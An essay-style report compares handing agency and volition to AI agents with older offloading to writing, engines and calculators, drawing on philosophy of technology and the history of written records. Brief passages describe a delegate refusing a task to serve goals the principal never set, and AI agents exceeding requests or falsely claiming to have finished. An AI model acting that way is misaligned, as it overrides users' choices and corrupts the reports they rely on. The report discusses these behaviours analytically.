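# Delegating agency and volition to AI, compared with offloading memory, labour and calculation

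## Offloading, delegation, agency and volition

People have long used writing to remember things, engines to do heavy labour and calculators to do arithmetic. In the mid-2020s software companies began to sell AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a stated goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with other software, often in the user's name. Psychologists usually describe the older uses of technology as offloading, whereas writers on AI agents tend to speak of delegation, a word that used to apply mainly to people. Whether the new word marks a real difference depends on what the person hands over to the machine in each case.

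### One errand, four aids

Suppose someone wants to book dinner at a restaurant for herself and five friends on Friday. She has written down in a notebook the restaurants people recommended, their telephone numbers, and the fact that one of the group does not eat fish. She does not have to remember these details, but she still has to read through them, choose a restaurant, call, and make sure it has the right day. If the party never turns up, she is the one who has to explain.

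She uses a calculator to check the cost against her £300 limit. A set menu at £42 a head comes to £252 for six, and a 12.5% service charge brings it to £283.50, so she can afford the place. The calculator did the arithmetic, but she decided that cost mattered, which numbers to multiply, and what the answer implied.

A booking script goes further, because it acts while she is doing something else. *Restaurant Reservations*, a page on a personal website, documents one. The user enters the venue, party size, date, time and when the restaurant releases its tables. The program attempts the booking at the release time, even if the computer was asleep, and then notifies the user whether it succeeded. The user makes every choice in the command before the program starts, and the command does not let the program try another restaurant if the first is full.

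With an AI agent she might type only that she wants a table for six on Friday evening, somewhere quiet and not too expensive, and that one guest does not eat fish. The agent searches, compares, chooses a restaurant and an hour, neither of which she named, and submits the booking. Some products already work roughly like this. According to Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026), people can describe the meal they want in ordinary words and get a confirmed reservation in a few steps. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Yelp were bringing bookings and waitlists into ChatGPT conversations. Users may still do more of the work than such announcements suggest. Tom's Guide's *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings* describes a routine in which the user picks from the restaurants on offer,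 adds contact details and confirms, whereas the agent in the example chooses the restaurant and submits the booking itself.

The errand has five parts. Setting the end is deciding to hold a dinner for six on Friday. Choosing the means is deciding on the restaurant, the time and how to book. Carrying out is making the call or submitting the form. Checking the result is confirming that the booking exists and is correct. Answering for the result is having to explain, apologise or pay if it goes wrong.

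The notebook and the calculator each help with one of these parts but don't take over all of it. The script takes over carrying out the booking and a little of the checking, since it reports whether the booking went through. The AI agent also takes over the choice of means, and usually much of the checking, because most of what she knows about the booking comes from the agent. In all four versions, she still sets the end and answers for the result.

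Most of this division has a precedent in research on software agents. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), a paper from Italy's National Research Council, treats a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it should produce. It separates choosing a plan from executing it. It also treats checking as a separate action, which the person delegating the task can leave to whoever does the task, give to a third party, keep, or assign to nobody. The scheme does not include accountability for the result, which is central to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. It argues that delegation is more than dividing up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

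Whether something is an end or a means can depend on how the action is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* gives a stock example in which someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On one influential view, this is a single event that is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Similarly, booking a particular restaurant is a means to having dinner with friends, but if the friends first met there and the whole point is to go back, the restaurant is part of the end. A workable rule is to count something as part of the end if the person would say the errand had failed without it.

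### Offloading and passive functions

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gave psychology its standard definition of the term, which is doing something physical to change how much information a task makes a person process, so that it takes less mental effort. Its everyday examples are tilting one's head to view a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. To include the muscular work that engines take over, this report defines offloading slightly differently, as using something outside the body or mind to reduce the work a task demands of a person, which excludes tilting one's head.

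Neither definition specifies what the outside thing does, and researchers have applied the word to very different aids. *Offloading under cognitive load* applies it to drivers who follow a navigation app. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* describes people offloading memory to search engines, computation to calculators, and reasoning and evaluation to generative AI. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner thinks this stretches the term too far. In *Offloading?*, he argues that people use paper to hold intermediate results so that they can go on thinking, whereas people who use AI hand over the thinking itself, which he calls outsourcing.

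Kirschner's distinction is useful, but he classifies the calculator inconsistently. He first lists it with hammers and word processors as a tool that does not do a person's thinking, and a little later with satellite navigation as an example of outsourcing. The five parts resolve this because they separate carrying out a mental operation, which the calculator does, from choosing the operation, which the person does. Kirschner applies a better test in passing when he says that a calculator performs the operations a person specifies, whereas an AI system decides which operations to perform.

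The calculator provides a passive function, a task that a device performs only when someone or something calls on it, in a way that its makers or users fixed beforehand. Storing a text on a page is another passive function. AI agents depend on passive functions too. OpenAI's *Restaurant reservation conversion spec* requires any restaurant app that plugs into ChatGPT's booking flow to follow a standard format for the tool's name and the input it accepts. The last step of the errand is therefore as mechanical for an AI agent as it is for the script. The difference is in whether the person or the software chose the function and filled in the values before that step.

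### Delegation and discretion

Delegation is giving another person or thing a task to carry out in one's place. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the delegate acts. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a range of delegation, from leaving the delegate nothing to decide to leaving it a great deal. At one extreme, the principal specifies the task completely and the delegate only has to execute it, as with the booking script. At the other, which they call open delegation, the principal names only a result or an abstract action, and the delegate has to find a plan. Discretion is the delegate's room to choose. It can extend to timing as well as method, as when someone asks a friend to book a table "if it looks as though we'll need one" and leaves the friend to judge whether they will.

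Principals delegate openly partly because they are busy. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that they also often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full instruction would need. For example, someone planning Friday's dinner on Monday doesn't know which quiet restaurants will still have a table for six at half past seven. Open delegation makes the result less predictable, since the better a delegate is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to return something other than what the principal had in mind.

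Their paper also grades the help a delegate can give. In literal help, the delegate books the table. In overhelp, it also arranges the taxis. In critical help, it gets the table by a different method from the one the principal specified, perhaps because the booking site was down. In what they call hyper-critical help, the delegate acts on interests that the principal had not considered, and neither does the task nor fully delivers its result. For example, it might decline to book because she had talked about saving money. The delegate is then changing the principal's goal rather than only choosing how to achieve it.

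Recent definitions of delegation to AI emphasise discretion and its limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a principal who transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, while keeping the authority recorded in a mandate. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve "delegation" for tasks more complex than a simple subroutine, which would exclude the calculator. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues observe that people who give an AI agent a task in ordinary language inevitably give it considerable discretion too, because a phrase such as "fix a piece of code" leaves nearly everything open. Older automated systems, by contrast, worked within a fixed set of possible actions.

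In the same study, Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure of conduct, such as exceeding the request or falsely claiming to have finished. They then asked 73 experienced users about such failures. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and the ratings record perceptions, so the study cannot show how often checking fails. But it suggests that people who let an agent choose how to do a task may find its conduct harder to check than they expect.

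### A thin and a thick sense of agency

The English word "agent" first appeared in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. Philosophers now mostly use "agency" more narrowly. According to the encyclopedia's entry on action, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which fire does not, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes human intentional action from what animals and fire do. On the view that became standard in the twentieth century, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons.

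AI researchers require much less for agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) offers a functional definition centred on producing actions towards an objective, and notes that its conditions for agency are significantly looser than those for human beings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and pursues complex goals there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

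"Agency" therefore has two senses here. In the thin sense, it is the capacity to choose means and act towards an end without being told each step. In the thick sense, an agent also has its own intentions, can give reasons for what it does, and is answerable for it. From here on, "agency" without a qualifier has the thin sense, which implies nothing about consciousness. A thermostat lacks even thin agency, since it follows one rule and chooses nothing. Thin agency does not make a program an agent in law, where the word has a separate meaning.

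Some critics would not apply the word "agency" to AI at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency requires one's own intention, an internal representation of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It concludes that AI systems have no agency in a meaningful sense, because their goals come from outside and any variation in their output comes from randomness that developers built in. This may well be right about thick agency, but it is a weak argument against thin agency, because an employee's goals at work also come from outside and we don't conclude that the employee makes no choices.

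Whether machines have the relevant internal representations is an open question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who ascribe mental states wherever doing so predicts behaviour see no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to machines, while those who require the right internal states find it far from obvious that machines have them. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, require an agent to maintain its own metabolism, so they count bacteria as minimal agents and exclude artificial systems. Thick agency also has levels. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes three: setting and pursuing goals through beliefs and desires, endorsing those beliefs and desires on reflection, and assessing them rationally.

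### Why volition is separate

Volition is deciding what to want and resolving to pursue it. Some philosophers reserve the word for a special inner act that causes bodily movement, but nothing here relies on that theory. The philosopher Alfred Mele's account of decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is close to the ordinary idea. A person who makes up her mind usually does so with the intention of settling a practical question, such as what to do on Friday.

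A person can delegate agency to AI without delegating volition. If she wants dinner and asks an AI agent to choose and book a restaurant, the agent exercises agency on her behalf, but the volition remains hers. If she no longer feels like going out, her reason for the booking is gone, however good the restaurant is. She can also delegate some of her volition while keeping her agency, for example by asking a chatbot what to do on Friday, accepting its first suggestion of dinner with friends, and then choosing and booking the restaurant herself.

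*Beyond Personhood* (2024) similarly distinguishes "mechanistic" agency, which is acting on information, from "volitional" agency, which is deciding in accordance with internal desires. Falcone and Castelfranchi build this separation into their method by expressly excluding from a delegate's autonomy the possibility that it has its own goals. Using a single word for both would hide the case that matters most for AI agents, in which people delegate many choices but, at least at first, still supply the desires that guide those choices.

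"At first" is a necessary reservation. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which grocery shop to use. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer goes, keeps going, and in time comes to look like a member of a social group, to others and to himself, that he would never have picked. In their contrasting version the user asks for good prices and quality, learns that Waitrose is nearer and Aldi cheaper, and chooses Aldi. The machine does the searching in both versions, but only in the second does the user apply his own standards to what it finds. The example is invented, so it is no evidence of how often such drift occurs. It does give a mechanism by which repeated choices of means could come to settle ends. (Their terms run nearly opposite to the ones here: Guingrich and colleagues say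 "delegation" when the person keeps the final judgement and "offloading" when it slips away.)

### The five parts in six cases

The table gives a first guess at who or what does each part. "Person" means the user or principal, which may be a firm.

| | Setting the end | Choosing the means | Carrying out | Checking the result | Answering for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Person | Person | Person; the page stores | Person | Person |
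| Engine | Person | Person | Engine supplies the force, person directs it | Person | Person |
| Calculator | Person | Person | Calculator, for the sum | Person | Person |
| Thermostat | Person | Designers, in advance | Thermostat | Thermostat, against its setting | Person or maker |
| Human assistant | Person | Assistant | Assistant | Both | Both |
| AI agent | Person | AI agent | AI agent | AI agent reports, person may check | Person or firms; disputed |

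The thermostat represents fixed-rule devices, which act unattended by rules their designers set in advance. The hypothesis is that users or designers choose the means with every aid up to and including the thermostat, whereas an AI agent chooses the means itself, much as a human assistant does. But an employer can hold the assistant accountable for a bad choice by demanding an explanation, withholding pay or dismissing him, and these measures do not have the same effect on software.

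Several findings would count against the table. The first column is too simple if writing or machinery changed what people wanted as well as how they got it. The thermostat's row would need to change if designers' rules sometimes leave a device real room to choose. The entry "person may check" would be misleading if people who use AI agents rarely look at what those agents did.

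## Technology as relief from human limits

The table above lists "person" under "setting the end" in every row, on the assumption that technology changes how people reach their ends but not the ends themselves. Philosophers of technology assumed much the same long before AI agents existed. From the 1870s onwards, several of them tried to explain everything from the hand axe to the automatic factory by starting with the human body. In their accounts, technology either makes up for what the body lacks or moves the body's abilities outside it. Some also put these transfers in order, from muscle to mind, so we can ask what they expected to remain with the person after the last transfer.

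### Kapp and the projection of organs

According to *Operations of Culture*, Ernst Kapp's *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877) is arguably the first philosophy of technology. Its central idea is organ projection, meaning that people project their own organs into the things they make. The axe externalises the arm, the lens the eye, and the telegraph network the nerves.

Kapp introduces the idea with an anecdote, translated in *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018). At a meeting of the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s, Carl Schultzenstein said that human beings everywhere have had to invent their own way of life, with art and science taking the place of animal instinct. Ferdinand Lassalle replied that this "absolute self-production" was the most profound point in humankind. Kapp builds on this reply, treating toolmaking as part of how human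 beings make themselves.

Later readers have tended to interpret tools in Kapp's theory as artificial limbs that compensate for a weak body. Scholz, in *Der Weltgeist in Texas*, argues that this reading leaves out half the theory, because Kapp also tried to explain how people gain knowledge through what they build. William Stewart, in a review excerpted in Velcro City's *Organ projection*, argues that Kapp does not see technology as making up for the body's shortcomings, because he draws no clear line between the body and the prosthesis.

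Organ projection is not much help in working out which parts of a task have moved from a person to a tool, because that requires a theory about the work rather than about the shape of the tool. It matches an axe to an arm, but the arm still has to swing the axe. The telegraph may carry messages as nerves do, but someone still decides what to send.

### Gehlen's poorly equipped human

In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), published in English as *Man in the Age of Technology*, the German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen starts from the limits of the human body. Other animals have specialised organs and instincts that fit them to a particular environment, but humans have weak senses, no natural weapons, no fur and unreliable instincts, so no particular environment suits them. They survive by acting, intelligently changing whatever conditions they find.

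DRZE's *Man as a deficient being* notes that this idea recurs throughout the history of philosophy, and that Gehlen was the first to build a whole theory of human nature around it, in *Der Mensch* (1940). He wrote the book while his career was flourishing under the Nazi regime. *Zucht und Leistung* records that he taught courses for party functionaries in 1936 and, until 1940, assessed new philosophy books for the office of Alfred Rosenberg, the party's ideologist.

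Gehlen distinguishes three things that a technique can do for an organ:

- It can replace an organ that people lack. Early weapons did the work of claws and fangs, and fire, where people used it for warmth, did the work of fur.
- It can strengthen an organ that people have. A stone in the hand hits much harder than a fist, and the microscope and the telephone extend the eye and the ear.
- It can relieve an organ of work. A cart with wheels makes it unnecessary to drag the load.

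A single device can do all three. Gehlen's example is the aeroplane, which replaces the wings people lack, outperforms any flying animal, and spares its passengers the effort of moving themselves over very long distances.

Only relief corresponds closely to offloading as this report defines it. A microscope, for example, does not reduce the work of looking, and usually gives the biologist much more to look at. Gehlen also means more by relief than saving effort. He counts habit as a form of relief because a routine movement no longer needs attention. He quotes the physiologist R. Wagner, who said that habit frees the cerebral cortex from everyday matters to deal with rarer and more demanding ones. Relief in this sense frees a person for other things, so they may not end up doing less.

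Gehlen says that people used technology to replace first organs, then organic materials and organic forces. Metal, concrete and synthetics replaced wood, leather and plant dyes, and steam and combustion engines replaced draught animals. As long as people depended on timber and animals, material culture could grow no faster than trees and herds did. Coal and oil removed that limit. Gehlen explains this trend with an idea from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, that the human intellect understands inorganic matter far better than it understands life, and so makes faster progress with it.

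Gehlen also notes that the oldest and most important inventions had no model in nature, which fits badly with organ projection. Nothing in the body or the landscape turns on an axle, and he observes that the old South American civilisations never invented the cart or the potter's wheel. He says that the bow and arrow, drilling wood to make fire, and the flint knife, whose sharp edge cuts along a guided path, also had no natural model.

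### Schmidt's three stages

Gehlen's account of where this development leads comes from Hermann Schmidt, a physicist who had chaired the control-engineering committee of the Association of German Engineers. In *Between Technology and "Humans"*, Liggieri (2023) describes Schmidt as the link between engineers and philosophers. Schmidt invited Gehlen to the association's 1953 conference on how technology was transforming human beings.

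Schmidt's law has three stages. With a tool, the user supplies the physical force and the mental effort. With a powered machine, technology supplies the force. With an automaton, technology also makes the user's mental effort unnecessary. For example, a carpenter with a handsaw pushes the blade and watches the line. With a powered saw, he only has to guide the wood. An automatic saw measures the plank, cuts it and stops, and he can be in another room. In every case, someone has already decided to make planks of that size.

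In Schmidt's law, people still set the purpose. As Gehlen quotes him, the automaton achieves by itself "the purpose that we have set ourselves", with no bodily or mental contribution from us. Schmidt thought that technology reached its methodical completion in automation, so his sequence has no later stage in which the machine also sets the purpose.

Gehlen adds that the three stages move inwards. People first hand over the work of particular organs, then physical force as such, and finally what he calls the circle of action, in which a person plans a movement, guides it, senses whether it is succeeding and corrects it. A hot-water tank closes this loop because a thermometer inside it measures the temperature and switches the heating current on or off, so the tank responds to the results of its own operation. The cars Gehlen knew did not close the loop, because they varied what they did only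 in response to the driver. In 1957 he already considered a car that steers itself, and so relieves the driver, technically conceivable. He warned against concluding that such devices are alive, arguing that a control loop and a living body share a form but are made of fundamentally different things.

The hot-water tank spares its user the "mental effort" of carrying out and checking the task, while the designers chose the means in advance. Schmidt's law would put a device that worked out how to heat the water in the same stage as the tank, because it would also spare the user mental effort. The law therefore does not distinguish the thermostat from the AI agent in the table above.

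Liggieri reports that Schmidt, alluding to Kant, called the human being the "purpose", "goal" and "absolute end" of a free action, but denied that a human being could be its absolute beginning. However, the person for whom something is done may not be the one who decides what is done. A hospital patient, for example, may be the purpose of everything the staff do and still have little say in it. The "we" in Schmidt's sentence is similarly imprecise, because a factory machine serves a purpose set by its owner, which the person who tends it may not share.

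Gehlen himself gives reasons to doubt that people set the purposes of technology as a whole, even though someone may well have set a purpose for each device. He quotes the industrialist Walther Rathenau, who wrote that mechanisation had grown up unintended and even unnoticed, rather than through any free and conscious agreement. He points out that inventors spent centuries on perpetual-motion machines without expecting any practical benefit, because a machine that ran by itself fascinated them. He also describes a modern experimental attitude in which people try out procedures to see what happens, in painting as much as in science.

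Another objection concerns individual devices. Gehlen compares the hand axe to atomic energy because both can serve as a useful tool or a deadly weapon, which implies that the purpose is entirely up to the user. According to the German philosophy journal der blaue reiter, critics such as Günther Anders replied that some technologies, such as the hydrogen bomb, have no noble use, and that a technology influences how it is used by making some purposes easy and others impossible. Schmidt's wording still holds, since people choose from what a device offers, but whoever designs the device has already narrowed that choice.

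### Leroi-Gourhan's sequence

The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan described a similar process over a much longer period in *Gesture and Speech*, first published in 1964. He called it exteriorisation and traced it step by step in the chapter *Gesture and Program*.

Other primates use their hands and teeth as tools. When early humans began to use stone choppers, the stone took over cutting and crushing, and the hand "ceased to be a tool and became a driving force". Hand-operated devices then took over part of the movement. A hooked stick for throwing spears, which he dates to around 13,000 BC, in effect gives the thrower a second elbow and forearm. In historical times, animals, wind and water, and eventually steam, took over the driving force too.

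Steam did not free the worker, however. Leroi-Gourhan writes that the nineteenth-century machine had neither a brain nor a hand, so a person had to stoke the fire, feed in the material and correct the machine's course. The machine still lacked a programme, a stored order of movements. Clockmakers had produced a limited version by fitting automata with cams, shaped wheels that each controlled one moving part, but changing the performance meant changing the mechanism. In the Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century, punched cards determined which threads the loom picked up, so the weaver could change the pattern by changing only the cards. Electronic machines added sensors that examine the material and correct the work as it proceeds.

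The next chapter, *The Expanding Memory*, traces a parallel development in how people store facts, from oral tradition through writing and card indexes to electronic machines. It notes that punched cards were first used in documentation more than a century after they were first used in weaving.

Leroi-Gourhan pays closer attention than Schmidt to what the worker loses. He argues that until the nineteenth century, a carpenter looked at the wood, drew on traditional knowledge to select a series of movements, and corrected the result if necessary. The operator of a machine that makes standard parquet flooring can feed in the wood without paying attention to the grain or the knots. Leroi-Gourhan accepts that this is an important social advance, but the operator has lost the choice of means and most of the checking, along with the muscular work. The machine's designers took over that choice and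 checking decades before any machine could choose a method for itself. A person can therefore lose discretion to a device that has none, and the entry for the thermostat, "designers, in advance", may also describe the experience of many factory workers.

His sequence also goes further than Schmidt's. He thought machines could already exercise judgement by 1964, meaning they could weigh possible answers against precedents stored in memory. The only further step he could imagine was a machine that put feeling into its judgements, "taking sides, waxing enthusiastic", or despairing at the size of its task. If such machines could also reproduce themselves, people would have nothing left to do. He thought machines were unlikely to displace humanity, and saw the danger in the people who would regulate them. He also held that a human being supplies the machine's programme, which sets out every step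 of the action in advance, so the machine's behaviour is closer to instinct than an animal's is. The machines he knew could therefore exercise judgement without wanting anything.

### Stiegler on what people lose

Johnson (2022) explains that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler used Leroi-Gourhan's account of prehistory as the basis for his own thesis that human beings and their technology determine each other. In *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, an essay on the website of his association Ars Industrialis, Stiegler draws the gloomier conclusion that the more knowledge people put into equipment, the less of it they keep.

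Stiegler gives the example of someone who loses a mobile phone and discovers that she no longer knows her friends' numbers, because only the phone stored them. In another of his examples, drivers who follow satellite navigation come to know less about driving, and he expected the system eventually to replace them. He extends Marx's account of the factory worker, whose skill passes into the machine, to consumers, who lose what he calls *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live well, to devices and the service companies that run them. *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, a later text, describes the web as having opened a new stage of this process.

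Stiegler argues that people's inner life takes shape through the marks and tools they make, so no inner self existed before they began to put things outside it. He therefore rejects the idea that technology gradually empties people who were once complete and capable. He cites the boy in Plato's *Meno*, who works out a geometry problem by drawing in the sand. The boy could not have held the figure steady in his head, and the drawing allows him to reason about it.

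The drawing and the phone both store something outside the head, so exteriorisation alone cannot explain why one builds knowledge and the other erodes it. Kirschner's distinction helps explain the difference, since the boy uses the drawing to go on thinking, whereas the driver receives a route that the system has already chosen. The telephone numbers are a less serious case because the phone's owner has given up only memorising and still decides whom to call. Stiegler's examples plausibly show that people stop practising what a device does for them, but they are anecdotes and don't establish his much stronger claim that people are left "interiorly empty".

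### Where the sequences end

Schmidt's sequence ends with a machine that achieves, unaided, a purpose people gave it. Leroi-Gourhan's sequence includes the same stage, then adds, as speculation, a machine that takes sides. In this report's terms, Schmidt allows technology to take over everything except volition, while Leroi-Gourhan can imagine it taking over volition too. Kapp has no comparable last stage and only compares the body with larger and larger things.

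The loss Stiegler ends with is harder to place, because he is describing the person rather than the machine. Consumers who no longer know how to live well are worse at deciding what to want, but no device has become better at it. Schmidt and Leroi-Gourhan both write as though machines gain whatever people lose. Stiegler's case suggests that volition may be an exception, since people could get out of the habit of setting their own goals without any machine having goals of its own.

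None of these writers says much about who is responsible for the result. They were describing where force and skill go, not when a carpenter or machine owner is to blame.

### Did the machines bring relief?

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that household machines, though advertised as a relief from work, had not reduced the hours that American housewives worked. Part of the reason was that the machines often saved work for someone else. The cast-iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men had less to chop, but the women who cooked on it came to prepare more elaborate meals. The washing machine made each load far easier, but housewives took on laundry that many families had previously sent out or left to servants, and people began to expect clean clothes more often.

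Appliances can save time on a given task, and washing a sheet by machine is clearly less work than washing it by hand. Cowan's finding shows that relief for an organ, or for one task, does not necessarily mean relief for a person, because the number of tasks and the people who do them can change at the same time. Gehlen's definition of relief as making room for something else allows for this, although his examples all consider only a single task.

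It also bears on the first column of the table. The housewife who washes twice a week because her family now expects it is pursuing a different end from her grandmother's. The washing machine did not choose the new standard, but it helped bring it about, and advertising and the disappearance of servants also contributed a lot. The entry "person" is therefore too simple if it suggests that people settle on their ends first and then look for a device to serve them.

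In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, argues that histories of technology like these usually run from one invention to the next, and so confuse the date when something was new with the period when people relied on it. For example, the German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks, but it depended heavily on horses for transport. A history of use would show tools, powered machines and automatic ones side by side in most years and most countries.

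This is a serious problem for Schmidt's law if it is meant as a timetable. It is less serious for Leroi-Gourhan, who says that later stages do not eliminate earlier ones. An automatic machine still depends on people to file metal, coil wire and assemble parts at some point in its manufacture and repair. Read this way, the stages describe different divisions of labour between people and devices, and these can coexist in one workshop or even one job.

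### Was there ever a deficient being?

Gehlen's starting point has drawn objections, several of them from people who otherwise agree with him about a good deal. Leroi-Gourhan treats the supposed weakness as an advantage. He argues that if the early human hand had adapted into a specialised tool, the result would have been a mammal very good at a few things. Because the hand stayed general, people can pick up pliers and then put them down. In *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural and Artificial*, Anyanwu compares Gehlen with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who holds that people create an artificial world out of freedom and not because survival forces them to. Gehlen and Ellul each have a point about different inventions. People in a cold climate would die without fire and clothing, but nobody needed the telephone to survive.

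Gehlen's defenders can reply that he never meant a list of missing parts. Grigenti (2016), in *Arnold Gehlen*, explains that the German word *Mangel* refers here to a general condition of inadequacy, whose core is a lack of specialisation. Nielsen (2023), in *"Tendency towards more life"*, reads the same helplessness as openness, which requires human beings to work out a relation to themselves. These readings bring Gehlen close to Leroi-Gourhan, but they also make his theory hard to test, since almost any invention can count as compensation for a general inadequacy. For example, horses also lack wings, but we don't call them deficient. Calling people deficient for lacking wings implies that they wanted to fly, so the aeroplane seems to fulfil a wish at least as much as it compensates for a deficiency.

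The order of events is also a problem, because tools are older than *Homo sapiens*. Gehlen dates the flint knife to about half a million years ago, and Stiegler dates the first stone tools to two or three million years ago. The naked, clawless body that Gehlen describes therefore evolved among ancestors who already used tools, and some of its weaknesses may have resulted from tool use rather than caused it.

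The rest of Gehlen's scheme can be kept without his idea that humans are deficient beings. It is still useful to ask whether a device replaces, strengthens or relieves an ability, provided one also asks whose ability it is and what that person does with the time saved. Schmidt's distinction between supplying force and controlling it is also still useful, if control is divided further into following a rule, checking the result and choosing the method. His claim that people set the purpose describes saws and hot-water tanks well, but it rests on the machines he knew and on his view of human beings. He gave no argument that a machine could not set a purpose.

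## Memory and writing

Stiegler worried that people lose whatever they put into their equipment. Ancient Greek writers already had this worry about writing, which is the first case in the table of six above. In that entry, the page stores the information and the person does everything else. This is roughly right, but remembering with a note involves several jobs, and the page takes over only one of them completely.

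### From a remark to a note and back

Suppose a colleague mentions over lunch that a restaurant has a quiet back room. A woman who will later plan a Friday dinner decides that this is worth keeping and that the colleague's story about the waiter isn't, which is selection. She writes "quiet back room, seats 8" in her notebook, which is recording. The words stay on the page for months without any effort from her, which is storage. When the dinner comes up, she has to remember that she made a note and then find it, which is retrieval. The last step is interpretation, in which she works out what the note means, for instance whether the room is quiet on Fridays or only on the Tuesday when her colleague ate there.

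A person who writes something in a notebook fully offloads only its storage. The notebook makes retrieval easier, because she has to remember only that the note exists, but it can't prompt her to look. She also still has to decide what to write down. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, asked people to learn pairs of words and let them save some of the pairs on a computer. Participants tended to save the pairs they found hardest, so they were judging their own memory before deciding what to save.

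Newer devices divide the steps differently. *Digital Technology and Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, points out that people can now search large photograph libraries on their phones within seconds, wherever they are. The phone therefore does most of the recording and much of the retrieval. An AI model that summarises a year of someone's notes also does some of the selection and interpretation, the two steps that require judging what matters.

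### Plato's two complaints

The best-known attack on writing comes from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus* (Harold Fowler's translation, on Perseus). Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his inventions, including writing, to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, and he calls the invention "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that pupils who read many things without a teacher will seem knowledgeable but remain mostly ignorant.

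"Reminding" is a fair description of what the notebook does, since the page supplies a prompt and the reader recalls the rest. Socrates accepts this use and says that a sensible man will write to store up reminders for the forgetfulness of old age. But people can also learn new things from books, or from an inscription that everyone has ignored for centuries, so he goes too far when he says that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject.

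Socrates's second complaint is that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A reader who asks what the words mean gets only the same words again. They reach both people who understand them and people who have no interest in them. When someone attacks them unfairly, they need their "father", the author, to defend them. Socrates contrasts them with the living speech of a person who knows the subject and can defend what they say and adapt it to the listener.

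The first complaint applies to any aid that spares people practice, including a phone's contact list or an AI model as well as a scroll. The second, in which Socrates compares writing to a painting, is that writing is passive. That does not describe a chatbot, which answers follow-up questions, rewords an explanation for a child and offers reasons when a user challenges it, or an AI agent, which also acts on what the user tells it.

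But Socrates's alternative to writing was the speech of someone who knows, which requires more than the ability to reply. He warned that even written words can seem to speak with intelligence. When only people could hold a conversation, a good answer to a follow-up question was fairly strong evidence that the speaker understood the subject, but it is weaker evidence now that software can produce one. His remark that writing needs its father to defend it still applies, because somebody has to answer for what a program writes or does, and that person is harder to identify than the author of a signed book.

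### How England learned to trust documents

A document can last for centuries, but it is little use in a land dispute unless people believe it. The historian Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (third edition, 2013) describes how England came to rely on documents between the Norman Conquest of 1066 and the death of Edward I in 1307. About 2,000 charters and writs survive from Anglo-Saxon England, and tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million in that century for smallholders and serfs alone.

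At the start of this period, most knowledge of who owned what was in living memory, and communities relied on their elders for it. A gift of land was a ceremony that people could see and hear, often with an object to remember it by. In *Tenacious Letters*, an article on early archives, Clanchy describes a broken knife that Durham Cathedral kept as the record of a twelfth-century gift by Stephen de Bulmer. A parchment label on the handle gives the details. The label is smaller than the knife, and Clanchy thinks people at the time considered the knife at least as important a record.

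To a traditionalist, the best evidence of a transaction was a man's own word in front of reliable witnesses. A messenger carrying his ring or knife was second best, and writing came third. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the word of three bishops outweighed letters from the pope. That side called the letters "sheepskins blackened with ink" weighted with a lump of lead.

People came to trust documents partly because the older practices were kept alongside them. One charter for Sele Priory had a seal, two handwritten crosses and the names of witnesses, and the donor's side also laid a Gospel book on the priory's altar. Seals helped because they were solid objects with a picture of their owner's status, so they meant something to people who couldn't read. As far as historians know, only the king had a seal for authenticating documents in the reign of Edward the Confessor,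 just before the Conquest. By Edward I's reign, a statute required even serfs to have one. The first archives were treasuries, usually in or next to a church, where charters lay among saints' bones, jewelled Gospels and finger rings.

Even Domesday Book, the 1086 survey of English property, was based on spoken testimony. According to the opening chapter of Clanchy's book, the inquiry probably heard more than 60,000 witnesses. A local jury's sworn testimony overrode all other proof, including documents, and clerks then recorded the juries' verdicts in Latin.

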